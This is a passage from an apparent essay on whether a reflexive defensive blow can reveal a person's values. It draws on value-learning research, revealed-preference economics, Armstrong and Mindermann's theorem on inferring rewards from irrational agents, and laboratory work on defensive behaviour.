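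Byrnes attributes appetitive behaviour to reinforcement learning in the brain, through which an animal acts and plans to repeat something that was rewarding in the past. Byrnes says that consummatory behaviour generally comes from innate motor programs in the brainstem. Vomiting is an example, because nobody learns by trial and error which muscles to contract. Byrnes also puts flinching in this group, which is broader than reflexes in the strict sense and could include fixed reaction patterns such as defensive fighting.

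By this division, the flinch in the corridor is not an attempt to get anything. The swing is less certain, but an obstacle like the rat's barrier could test it. Suppose the hand has pinned the man's right arm. If he uses his left elbow instead, he is changing his means to reach an end, as the mother rat does. If the pinned arm just jerks, the swing looks more like an innate program.

Byrnes gives caveats that keep this test from being decisive. Learning can produce a rigid movement if there is only one good way to do something and every animal discovers it early. Learning can also affect when an innate program starts. For example, a man who found at school that lashing out made bullies let go may now strike sooner than other people, even though the blow itself is innate. An observer could then learn something about what once brought him relief from how readily he strikes, though not from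 the form of the blow.

The fact that a defensive strike is innate does not by itself rule it out as evidence of a person's values. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes argues that all human desires, even the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from an innate reward function centred on the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *Social drives 1*, he defines a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good as an end in itself, but a brainstem program can move an arm without any such concept. If a man strikes out by reflex when someone grabs him, the grab may still leave him with a new aversion. If he then takes a longer but better-lit route for the next month, the detour is, on Byrnes's account, better evidence of what he wants than the blow was.

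The same essay supports the earlier point that the blow is weak evidence of the man's feelings for a friend he had not recognised. Byrnes argues that if Alice does not know Bob is suffering, her failure to help him is almost no evidence about her sympathy for him. The man's distress on seeing his friend doubled up would be stronger evidence. But sympathy is unpleasant, and Byrnes thinks it also leads people to avoid looking at suffering, so a man who turns away is not necessarily callous.

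A blow struck in anger may involve a brief judgement. In *Valence & Normativity* (2023), Byrnes describes each thought as having a valence, a signal of how good or bad it seems. If the thought of getting out of bed seems good, the person probably gets up. If the thought of hitting someone seems good to an angry man and he does it, his brain has made what Byrnes calls a snap normative assessment. Further thoughts might have reversed it, which fits Watson's point that a desire can make its object seem worth pursuing only while the desire lasts.

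### Values as concepts with feelings attached

People can choose against their own wishes even when nobody has startled them. In one experiment, three-year-olds could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they would get the treats on the other tray. They often pointed to the five anyway. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) uses this result to argue that preference in the economist's sense, meaning whatever a person's choices reveal, is inadequate as a definition of value because it implies that these children prefer fewer treats.

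Sotala's alternative uses the distinction in reinforcement learning between reward, the signal an agent receives now, and the value of a situation, which depends on the rewards the agent can expect to reach from it. He suggests that human values are concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person has come to value these concepts for their own sake. The brain may record each concept's value partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with it. For example, someone who was assaulted on a street may later feel afraid at the thought of walking there. The bad feeling has spread from the assault to the street, much as a learning program passes value back to earlier situations.

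On this view, the values of the man in the corridor would lie in how he feels about being attacked and about his friends. As on Sripada's account, the blow expresses those values only if they helped to produce it. If they did not, it may be no better a guide to his values than the children's pointing. However, if the man was already frightened and hit out sooner because of it, his blow is evidence of how he saw the corridor. Sotala cites work on how a person alone outside at night starts to divide the surroundings into dangerous and safe, and suddenly finds familiar routes unpleasant.

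The definition may count too many things as values. Sotala describes someone who fears snakes, turns down a trip to the zoo, and then becomes anxious about any situation in which a friend might suggest one. It would be odd to say that this person values not being invited. Sotala gives priority to things people like over things they merely want, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, though he calls this a preliminary conjecture. This helps with a drug addict's craving but not with the phobia, because the anxious person finds the invitations unpleasant. He also concedes that his framework does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

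The philosopher Sara Aronowitz makes the opposite complaint about such definitions in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), arguing that identifying values with the brain's explicit representations of value or reward is incomplete. Her title suggests that some values may lie in the possibilities a person considers. Two men might both walk away from an insult, one after weighing whether to hit and the other without thinking of it. That difference seems relevant to their values, but it would not help interpret an innate blow, because the man did not select it from a set of possibilities.

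### Explaining away a feeling

People do not always know what they value, and they find out partly from how things feel. In *Reward is the evidence from which we learn about our values*, the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell propose that people use the reward signals in their brains as evidence about their values and weigh that evidence much as they weigh evidence about anything else.

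Their example is a diner who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. When someone tells her that they are ant larvae, she is disgusted and thinks less of them. Someone else says that they are very healthy, and her opinion rises again without any pleasant sensation, because she already values health. Later she considers that the disgust might reflect her values or might come from a hardwired aversion to putting insects in her mouth. Because she knows that she has the aversion, the disgust is weaker evidence about her values than it first seemed, and she partly reverses her low opinion of the dish. Lorell describes this as an incomplete case of explaining away.

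In the corridor, the corresponding evidence would be what the man felt, since a punch is not a reward signal. If he felt a rush of satisfaction as it landed, he should not conclude that he enjoys hurting people, because relief at getting free could produce that feeling in almost anyone. If the satisfaction grew when he recognised his friend, relief would no longer explain it. An observer, who sees the punch but not the feeling, has less evidence than the man.

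In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell treat reward signals as evidence of a person's values, which they define as whatever consistent valuation best summarises a large number of those signals. They compare the signals to a television picture. If half the screen suddenly turns blue, a viewer concludes that the television is faulty, not that half of the object on the screen has turned into a blue square. Similarly, someone who feels a drug rush can attribute it to the drug. By this standard, one burst of satisfaction in a dark corridor should be weak evidence of the man's values if it is inconsistent with everything else he has enjoyed.

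A commenter on the follow-up objected that some drug users do not disown the rush, but say that the drug is wonderful and that they want more of it. Whether people treat a signal as interference or as their own may depend on how they would like to see themselves. This is a serious problem in the corridor case, because a man who has just hit his friend has an obvious motive to blame a reflex. Another man might have the same feelings and claim the punch as his own. Wentworth and Lorell can accept that the signals sometimes leave the answer open, as ordinary evidence often does, but then something other than the signals has to settle it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theorem about irrational agents raises a similar difficulty for anyone who has only behaviour as evidence.

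### Emotions shared with other mammals

The diner also needs to know which of her reactions are hardwired, and scientists disagree about how much of human emotion is hardwired. Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, roughly divide human values into three components: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They hope an AI system that starts with a reasonably accurate picture of human values could learn the rest from fewer examples and do less harm while learning. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp, whose work they cite, counted fear and rage among the emotional systems that mammals share.

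A system with this starting point would predict that nearly anyone would resist being seized, so it could explain the blow without assuming a taste for violence. But treating everything on a list of mammalian motives as a value is risky, as Watson's furious squash player illustrates. Shared emotional systems are probably a better guide to what provokes people than to what they would defend when calm.

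Researchers disagree widely about whether emotions are innate. Sarma and colleagues cite Panksepp and Antonio Damasio for the view that emotions originate in programs that evolution has conserved. They cite Joseph LeDoux and Daniel Pine, and Lisa Feldman Barrett, for the more recent suggestion that people construct emotions mostly through social inference. Barrett also suggests that research on emotion in animals may depend on questionable interpretations and unreliable methods. Sarma and colleagues want researchers to identify the most important findings and controversies, and to replicate the findings where they can, before AI designers rely on them.

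If Barrett is right, the man's fear depends partly on how he has learned to interpret a hand in the dark, so an observer could infer something about his upbringing from that fear. This would not necessarily make the blow more revealing, because the movement could be innate even if the fear is not. Experiments on the brain's defence circuits are more directly relevant to the movement.

### Preferences of the body

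On the opposing view, researchers who look for values only in the brain show a bias typical of people who work with their minds, and AI systems should respect the values of the whole body. The body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and acidity within narrow limits. On this view, if a person's regular choices reveal preferences, so does this regulation, and conscious wishes are a poor guide to it. The brain makes up only about 2 per cent of the body's mass, and people had to dissect corpses to learn anatomy because they are not aware of everything their organs do.

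The argument is most persuasive where machines put bodies at risk. A self-driving car that is about to crash needs more information than its passengers' preference to live. It may be able to brake and steer in ways that protect particular body parts, and a dancer may need her knees more than a professor does. A passenger with a new hip may never have thought about what a side impact would do to it, in which case nothing he has said or chosen would indicate that the car should protect it.

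By this standard, the blow is strong evidence of the man's values, because his body acted to protect itself before he could decide anything. A robot that gripped people from behind would be acting against a preference of their bodies, even if none of them had ever mentioned it.

However, part of the body can have a function that the person does not want it to perform. The immune system protects the body from foreign tissue, so it attacks a donated kidney that a patient has waited years for. Doctors who suppress the attack are acting on her values. Someone who defines values by the body could reply that her body also needs the new kidney to clean her blood. But then the body's needs conflict, so someone has to choose between them, and doctors ask the patient to do so.

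People do not automatically want whatever their motives evolved to achieve. Sotala describes a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which agents could do nothing to increase their evolutionary fitness during the first half of their lives. The reward function that led to the highest fitness rewarded them in that period for learning simple behaviours they would need later, so they were, in effect, playing for the sake of playing. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* gives a similar account of people, whose brains reward food, warmth and play because signals tied directly to survival or reproduction would come too late to learn from. A child can love climbing trees without caring about the skills she gains from it.

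The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *On Valence* that pleasant and unpleasant feelings represent adaptive value or disvalue. If so, the man's alarm represented the hand as bad for him in evolutionary terms. But he can feel alarm without caring about evolutionary success, which many people knowingly forgo when they decide not to have children.

A defensive strike has a protective function, which explains why humans have the reflex but not whether a particular man cares about what it protects. How he crosses roads and what he tells his doctor are better evidence of that. People who propose defining values by the body are right that designers need detailed knowledge of physiology. A car should protect a dancer's knees because she wants to go on dancing, and its designers can learn from physiology what she needs to do so.

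### Inferring values from other values

An observer who knows that someone wants to dance can infer that she values her knees without seeing her protect them. Such inferences are central to de Font-Reaulx's argument. In one of his examples, Miriam wants to avoid the flu and believes that a vaccine would help, so an observer can infer that she values being vaccinated. An IRL program whose only data was her getting the injection might infer that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. It would then have no way to infer that she wants to avoid the flu.

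De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula for the value V of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + … + Impact(o, xₙ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values the outcome o for its own sake. Each impact is how much o changes the expected value of some further outcome x, according to the person's beliefs.

Suppose the man in the corridor gives no value to hitting for its own sake, 100 to escaping unharmed and 0 to being harmed (the numbers are invented). If an attacker has hold of him, he believes his chance of escaping unharmed is 0.7 if he hits and 0.4 if he does not, so hitting is worth 70 minus 40, or 30. If the hand is his friend's, he is safe either way, so hitting gains him nothing. But he gives a value of minus 50 to his friend's being hurt, and a punch has a 0.8 chance of hurting his friend, so hitting is worth minus 40. A program that inferred from the punch that he had a positive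 r for hitting people would make the same mistake as one that inferred that Miriam liked injections.

These numbers describe what the man would choose if he had time, but they do not show that any such calculation caused the blow. An innate blow might come just as fast whether hitting was worth 30 to him or minus 40, in which case it is not evidence of either number. An observer could still be confident that the man did not want to hurt his friend, because that follows from other things he is known to care about.

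De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI system should do when a value depends on a false belief, as when someone values smoking because he thinks it is almost harmless. The corridor is an easier case, since the man would hardly want help hitting a friend he had mistaken for an attacker. A greater difficulty for the method is that an observer who infers values from other values must already know some of them, and must learn at least some of those from what people do.

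## What observed behaviour can prove by itself

Economists have a method for inferring what people want from their behaviour alone. In papers published in 1938 and 1948, Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of the consumer on purchases instead of satisfaction, which can't be observed. If a shopper buys apples when she could have bought pears with the same money, she has revealed a preference for apples. The method also requires consistency, so she must not buy pears on another day when she could still afford the apples. From enough consistent purchases, an economist can work out a ranking that predicts what she will buy next.

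Taken literally, this method implies that the man in the corridor prefers hitting to standing still, because he hit when he could have stood still. Samuelson was writing about purchases, but an economist who refuses to consider what goes on in people's heads has no obvious way to treat a punch differently.

Amartya Sen argued in several works that people's choices can differ from their preferences. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he pointed out that people sometimes act from commitment, as when someone works to stop torture that does not make her own life any worse. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), he imagined a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken one if there had been two. Judged only by her choices, she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. Her manners explain the difference, but an observer could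 not learn about them from a list of her choices.

Both of Sen's characters choose deliberately, but the man in the corridor may not have chosen at all. If he didn't, his behaviour could be an even worse guide to his preferences than theirs is to their own.

### When the same options lead to different choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, tried to keep choice as the guide to a person's welfare while allowing for people whose choices conflict. Their final version appeared in 2009. They describe a choice situation by the set X of available options and an ancillary condition d, which is a feature of the situation that may affect what the person does but that a policymaker should not count as part of the outcome. Examples are the order of dishes on a menu and a number that someone happened to mention beforehand. C(X, d) stands for the options that the person is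 willing to choose from X under condition d. Bernheim and Rangel then define a ranking, P*:

x P* y if, in every situation (X, d) where both x and y are available, y is not in C(X, d).

x ranks above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this ranking is never circular, and that no other rule that always respects people's choices can rank more pairs of options.

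In the corridor, suppose the man can either hit whoever is behind him or turn and look, and let the ancillary condition be whether he is calm or startled:

C({hit, look}, calm) = {look}

C({hit, look}, startled) = {hit}

Almost anyone who knew him would say that he would rather have looked. It therefore seems too cautious to conclude that he ranks neither option above the other just because he has chosen each when the other was available.

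Even calling the startle an ancillary condition takes a judgement. An economist could instead treat it as part of the options, so that hitting while startled and hitting while calm are different options. The man's choices would then not conflict, because he would prefer to hit whenever he is startled. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the choice for him. A car's colour is part of the option because it stays the same whoever picks the car. If a calm bystander could decide whether the man's arm moved, the startle would no longer influence the decision, which suggests that it is ancillary. But Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare, presumably because it changes how much a person gains from eating. Fright could likewise change how much the man gains from getting free.

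Bernheim and Rangel also allow an economist to discard choices a person made while misperceiving her options because her attention, memory or forecasting failed. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step into traffic coming from the right. Nobody concludes that these visitors want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel would accept evidence from psychology and neuroscience that such a failure occurred, but they would still judge the visitors' welfare by choices the visitors made while paying attention to the traffic.

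This rule gives a sensible result if the man knew that friends were nearby but reacted as though the hand could only be an attacker's. An economist would discard the startled choice and conclude that the man prefers looking to hitting. It works less well for a visitor to a haunted house who knows that an actor is about to grab her and hits him anyway. If the blow was a true reflex, she would have hit him even with perfect recall, so a momentary lapse of memory would not explain it.

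Bernheim later proposed a stricter test, which Thoma (2021) summarises in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*. Under this test, a choice is a mistake only if the person based it on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information available to them, and would have chosen differently had they understood the options correctly. A true reflex meets neither condition, because the person did not base it on any understanding of the options and would have struck anyway. Oddly, the more automatic a blow is, the less it qualifies as a mistake. An economist can reasonably avoid this result by not counting reflexes as choices and leaving them out of the data. But she then has to separate choices from other movements before she applies the theory, so she cannot use the theory to separate them.

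Bernheim and Rangel argue that the man could not settle the matter by saying in advance which of his choices should count, because that would be one more choice. He would make it while calm, so it could not decide neutrally between what he does when calm and what he does when startled. Giving it special authority would require a further choice, and so on. Watson makes a similar objection to Frankfurt's higher-order desires. Also, not everyone would side with their calm behaviour. A woman who often walks home alone at night might be glad that she would strike before she had time to think.

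### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who correct people's choices for the effects of psychology and treat the result as what those people really want. They argue that this approach models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has explained how the inner agent is supposed to think. In an experiment they discuss, the median value placed on a coffee mug was $7.12 among students who already had one and $3.12 among students choosing between a mug and money. This difference does not show that psychology is hiding the students' true price for a mug, even though it looks irrational.

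They think Bernheim and Rangel's deletion rule has much the same fault. To test the idea of an inner agent, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a vast memory but is otherwise an ordinary man. They ask whether the position of a cream cake on a cafeteria counter would influence him any less than it influences other people. If the blow comes before thought, he would have no advantage in the corridor either, and would hit his friend like anyone else. To imagine a version of the man who does not hit, an economist has to remove his reflex as well as perfect his reasoning, and then explain why this altered man should be the authority on what the real one values.

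The objection has less force here than in the mug case. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are fairly uncontroversial mistakes, such as paying a higher tariff for exactly the same energy. Hitting a friend in the dark seems similar. An observer can call it a mistake by supposing only that the man did not want his friend hurt, without supposing that he has a complete hidden ranking of everything he might do.

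Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel along these lines. On her account, people construct their preferences from more basic desires and can make mistakes in doing so. In her example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth passes over a mince pie because she does not know it is meat-free. An economist can discard that choice by appealing to the vegetarian's actual desires. Those desires may not settle every other choice, but Bernheim and Rangel's ranking allows for gaps. *The Econ within or the Econ above* also tries to do without the inner agent, by distinguishing the structure of rational attitudes from the procedure of reasoning. Sugden (2021) nevertheless maintained that most of this kind of economics relies on one.

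Thoma's defence is convincing for the mince pie, but it limits what behaviour can prove by itself. Bernheim and Rangel wanted to respect choices without asking what lies behind them. If underlying desires are the standard, an observer needs to know something about them before deciding which behaviour to discard. In the corridor example, she would have to know that the man wished his friend no harm before deciding whether the blow was evidence of his wishes.

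### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives this problem a mathematical form. A policy π specifies what a person does in every possible situation. A reward function R describes what a person wants, using numbers from −1 to 1. A planner p turns any reward function into a policy, so p(R) is what a person with that planner would do if he wanted what R describes. The planner includes all of a person's skill, bias and clumsiness. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

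To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that she already knows the whole policy. She can predict exactly what the man would do in any corridor, with any hand on him. She still cannot work out what he wants, because of their Theorem 1:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner p that returns π whatever reward function it receives, so p returns π when it receives R. The second part of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π at all, some reward function will make it do so. This follows from the definition of being able to produce π.

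A man who hits when grabbed and looks when calm could therefore want peace, violence or nothing at all. The planner in the proof is compatible with every reward function, so limiting the number of compatible pairs of planner and reward function would not narrow down what an agent might value. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, an early version of the argument, had suggested that it would.

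An economist who uses revealed preference assumes that a person is fully rational, then looks for the reward function that fits their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as a good approximation in many cases, but point out that someone who fails to achieve a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

Armstrong gives an informal example of a machine that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a button marked X, and then switches to another. X might override the machine's desire to press the first button, allow it to press the second as it always wanted, or change what it wants. The grab in the corridor could likewise make a peaceful man hit against his wishes, remove a violent man's restraint, or make a man want to hit for as long as the fright lasts.

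The uncertainty matters for a machine meant to help him. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, the difference between the reward an agent could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. Whatever a machine does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function. The man's behaviour alone cannot rule out that this reward function is his.

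### Why simplicity does not help

Many different theories fit any set of observations, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simplicity does not eliminate absurd accounts of what people want, and they describe three absurd pairs to show why.

Let R_π be the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else, so that R_π(s, a) = 1 if π(s) = a. The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation. Given R_π, it reproduces the person's policy π, because the action the person takes is the only one worth 1. A planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward produces the same behaviour when given −R_π, because the action with the highest value under R_π has the lowest value under −R_π.

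| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the man |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π for any reward function | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and hitting when grabbed is just what he does |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | R_π | He wants to do exactly what he does, including hitting when grabbed |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −R_π | He dislikes everything he does and would rather do anything else |

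Armstrong and Mindermann measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that can generate it (its Kolmogorov complexity). A program that generates the simplest pair of planner and reward function compatible with the man's behaviour needs only a short addition to compute his policy, because it just has to apply the planner to the reward function. Another short addition produces any of the three absurd pairs from the policy. Each absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

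A plausible account of the man is probably longer, because it has to include the many details of his irrationality. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to reproduce oddities like this, along with how easily the man startles and how soon he recovers. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that plausible pairs are more complex, and they support this with arguments but do not prove it.

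Simplicity also fails to distinguish a plausible account from its opposite. Suppose the man wants his friends to be safe and usually acts sensibly to protect them. If the signs of the planner and the reward are both reversed, he wants his friends hurt but pursues this so badly that he keeps them safe. The second account predicts the same behaviour and takes only slightly longer to write down.

This argument depends on the choice of programming language, because one could design a language in which the plausible account is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to reasonable languages, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Rohin Shah, introducing Armstrong's informal version, cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the other ways machine-learning researchers favour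 simple models, though he still regards it as a sign that those methods would fail too. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still does not favour the plausible account.

Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a trick for getting round this requirement, which is to divide the possible situations into two groups and use the indifferent planner in one and the greedy planner in the other. But a planner that is indifferent in only some situations is also a good description of a person with reflexes.

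### The reflex as an indifferent planner

As an account of a whole human being, the indifferent planner is ridiculous. As an account of a reflex, it is exactly right. Let S₁ be the situations in which someone has just grabbed the man from behind. If his blow is a true reflex, then for every s in S₁ and every reward function R,

p(R)(s) = hit.

Outside S₁, the planner may be as sensible as anyone's. Armstrong and Mindermann use this kind of mixed planner to describe a person whose preferences a machine has overridden with propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. If we replace the surgery with a grab, three accounts fit the man's behaviour. He may plan rationally throughout and want to hit anyone who grabs him. Or the reflex may move his arm, either when he would have wanted to hit anyway or when he doesn't want to hit. His behaviour rules out only that he plans rationally and doesn't want to hit,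 because then he would not have hit.

How strongly the blow counts as evidence therefore depends on what the observer already believed about the man's planner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man who loves striking people always hits when grabbed, and that a man who does not love it hits only if the blow is a reflex, which happens whatever he wants. An observer who thinks it 95 per cent likely that the blow is a reflex should use a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.95, or about 1.05. If she thinks it only 5 per cent likely, the ratio is 1 divided by 0.05, or 20. The same blow is very weak evidence in the first case and strong evidence in the second, and she cannot tell from the blow alone which figure to use.

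More observations do not settle by themselves whether the man can help hitting. Suppose an experimenter promises him £1,000 if he stands still the next time someone grabs him. If he hits anyway, most people would conclude that he cannot help it, but his behaviour also fits a reward function that makes hitting worth more than £1,000 to him whenever someone has hold of him. To rule this out, the experimenter has to assume that in the moment after the grab the man still cares about money, and about as much as before. That assumption is sensible, but the man's behaviour does not prove it.

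One could exclude indifferent planners on the grounds that a process that ignores what a person wants is not planning. This would rule out one absurd account of the whole person, but also the most plausible account of the blow. An observer who followed the rule strictly would have to look for something the man wanted that explained why he hit his friend.

### Normative assumptions

People judge one another's wants and failings all the time, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour. These assumptions, which they call normative, include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

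In the corridor case, it would help to assume that people's basic wants do not change in the half second after someone grabs them. If the man has avoided fights all his life, it is then very unlikely that he loves striking people only when he is grabbed. The assumption is not always safe, because fear and anger can temporarily change what people want, but it is easier to accept over a fraction of a second than over an evening.

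Another normative assumption is that people's later attitude to what they did shows whether they wanted to do it. The posts that followed *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* considered regret as a source of such assumptions, along with people's answers, emotions and narratives. The man's horror when he sees his friend would then be evidence that he did not want to hit him. Watson's test of what someone would defend when calm and Bernheim and Rangel's rule about misperceived options could be used in the same way.

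These assumptions can give different answers. A man who has never started a fight might hit a stranger who grabs him and feel pleased afterwards. The stability of his wants suggests that the blow was a reflex, but his lack of regret suggests that he approves of it. Both may be true, since a person can be glad of something he did not choose. An observer who wants a single verdict has to decide whether she is asking what caused the blow or what he thinks of it.

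A more ambitious proposal treats apparently irrational behaviour as rational for the environment in which it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes humans have roughly the same goals as evolution. Defining values by the body has the same weakness.

### Evidence from inside the brain

Theorem 1 is about behaviour, and two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls rather than folds against Bob. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confident manner, that his hand is stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

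An observer who could read the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls if she expects to win, or estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if she expects to lose. But the parts of a brain are not labelled, so the observer would need a way to work out what each part represents, including whether the supposed estimate of winning really is one. The early version of the argument likewise granted that the wiring of a brain might reveal more than behaviour does, but only with extra assumptions.

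Evidence from the brain could still do much to settle the corridor case. Suppose neuroscientists traced the signal from the man's skin to his arm and found that it bypassed every circuit whose activity varies with what he wants. That would be strong evidence that his planner is indifferent in this situation, even if no observation of his behaviour could show it. To identify those circuits, they would probably look for ones that predict his choices when he has plenty of time, which assumes that his unhurried choices show what he wants. Few people would dispute that about most choices, and it assumes far less than a complete theory of how rational he is.

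## Laboratory evidence on how the brain produces a defensive strike

Nobody can precisely trace the signal behind the corridor blow in a living person, because the best methods involve cutting, silencing or stimulating small parts of the brain. Researchers have used these methods in rats, mice and cats, and have compared some of the results with brain scans and the effects of brain damage in people.

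### From the hand to the blow

The man feels the hand, he may hear a scuffle, and if his friend pulls him, the balance organs in his inner ears detect the movement. Touch, sound and a sudden change of balance can each set off a startle, and together they set off a stronger one. A startle helps protect against an attack from behind, where mammals cannot see, by shortening and stiffening the muscles of the neck and back. This makes it harder for a predator to do damage.

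The startle is quick because its path through the brain is short. Signals from the ear pass through two groups of cells in the brainstem and then reach the neurons that drive muscles in the face, neck, back and legs. In rodents, the response comes within 6 to 10 milliseconds of a loud noise. In people, the muscles around the eye typically respond after about 40 milliseconds, those in the neck after about 60, and those in the arms and legs somewhat later.

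The man's flinch therefore begins before he can do anything deliberate. Even people waiting to press a button when they feel a touch or hear a sound usually take about 150 milliseconds to press it. Eye movements towards an unexpected event tend to start after about 200 milliseconds, and the head and body take longer to follow. The blow is harder to time because few experiments involve grabbing people from behind, but a swing that follows a turn probably lands half a second or more after the grab.

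The man can use that time to stop himself only after he learns that something is wrong. In experiments on stopping, people usually need 200 to 250 milliseconds after a signal to cancel a movement they are about to make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he glimpses his friend's face 400 milliseconds after the grab and his fist lands at 550. He could not cancel the punch until about 600 milliseconds, after it had landed. If his friend had spoken at the moment of the grab, the man might have had time to stop.

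The same delay affects an angry punch. In about the last fifth of a second, nobody can stop a punch, even a deliberate one, because of something he has only just seen. The man may therefore still have decided to hit, even if he could not stop once he saw who was there. Frankfurt's test of whether a person could have intervened is informative only about the earlier part of the movement.

A fast start also doesn't show that a movement was unplanned. Valls-Solé and colleagues reported in 1999 that people who had prepared a quick movement started it much sooner than usual when a startling noise accompanied the signal to move. The startle apparently triggered the prepared movement from the brainstem without further input from the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain on which planning largely depends. A man who had heard footsteps and got ready to hit could therefore start an intended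 punch almost as quickly as a reflex.

### Six kinds of defence

Timing cannot distinguish between the possibilities, so neuroscientists classify defensive behaviour by what controls it. In three of their six categories, a stimulus triggers the behaviour regardless of what the animal wants at the time. In the other three, the behaviour depends on an outcome the animal expects.

| Category | Source | Depends on the expected outcome? | Possible example in the corridor |
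|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Innate | No | He flinches as the hand lands |
| Fixed reaction pattern | Innate | No | He freezes, bolts or fights |
| Habit | Learned | No | He throws a punch he has drilled for years |
| Action–outcome behaviour | Learned from results | Yes | He twists in a way that has freed him before |
| Implicit deliberation | Worked out without awareness | Yes | He backs towards the exit without noticing that he has chosen a route |
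| Explicit deliberation | Worked out consciously | Yes | He feels afraid and decides to hit and run |

An animal can learn an action–outcome behaviour by seeing what follows when it does something. Deliberation lets a person choose an action without having experienced its outcome. For example, someone who has always escaped trouble by running may decide to swim when trapped on a riverbank, because he works out that it would succeed. People can do some of this reasoning without awareness, and an observer may not be able to tell whether a person decided consciously or made up the reasons afterwards.

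Experiments on rats support the division between reactions and actions. A tone warns the rat that a shock is coming, and at first the rat freezes. With practice, it learns to make a movement that turns off the tone and prevents the shock. Freezing depends on a pathway to the midbrain from one part of the amygdala, a brain structure that helps detect threats. The learned movement depends on a different part of the amygdala and its connections to the striatum, which is involved in selecting actions. When researchers destroyed the part that drives freezing, rats stopped freezing and learned to avoid the shock more easily. Some rats that had frozen too much to avoid it at all began to avoid it normally.

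This is good evidence that a reaction can interfere with what an animal would otherwise do to protect itself. An observer who saw only the rats that froze might have concluded that they did not mind the shocks. This reading makes the normative assumption that the rats that avoided the shocks show what rats want, but few people would object to it for electric shocks.

The evidence for defensive habits was weaker when neuroscientists proposed the taxonomy. They relied partly on parallels with food-seeking habits, because nobody had yet applied to learned avoidance the standard tests of whether a response changes with the value of its outcome.

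Because the taxonomy classes defensive fighting as a fixed reaction pattern rather than a reflex, the blow may be more informative than a blink. Whether an animal fights, freezes or runs depends on its surroundings and on what it has learned to treat as a threat. If the man fought where another would have frozen, an observer may learn something about how each man's brain registered the situation. But the blow is still not a choice under this classification, because the grab elicits it.

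### How closeness changes the response

A threat's distance strongly affects how an animal reacts. In *Defensive responses*, Tseng, Schaefke and colleagues describe how rodents behave as a predator gets nearer. Before any sign of danger, they explore cautiously and prefer dark, sheltered places. When they detect a predator, they freeze, which makes them harder to notice and prepares their muscles for action. If it attacks, they run if they can, or stay frozen. At the closest range, usually when the predator is touching them, they fight back or feign death.

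The man was grabbed without first going through the earlier stages, in which he could have looked and listened. Because he had almost no opportunity to check, his blow is poor evidence that he is the sort of person who hits before checking.

*The ecology of human fear* describes work in which Robert and Caroline Blanchard placed a rat in a box at different distances from a cat. Far from the cat, the rat froze, or fled if it had an escape route. Nearer, it panicked and either fled or fought. The rat presumably wanted to survive just as much at both distances, so the change in its behaviour is evidence of the cat's position, not of a change in what the rat cared about.

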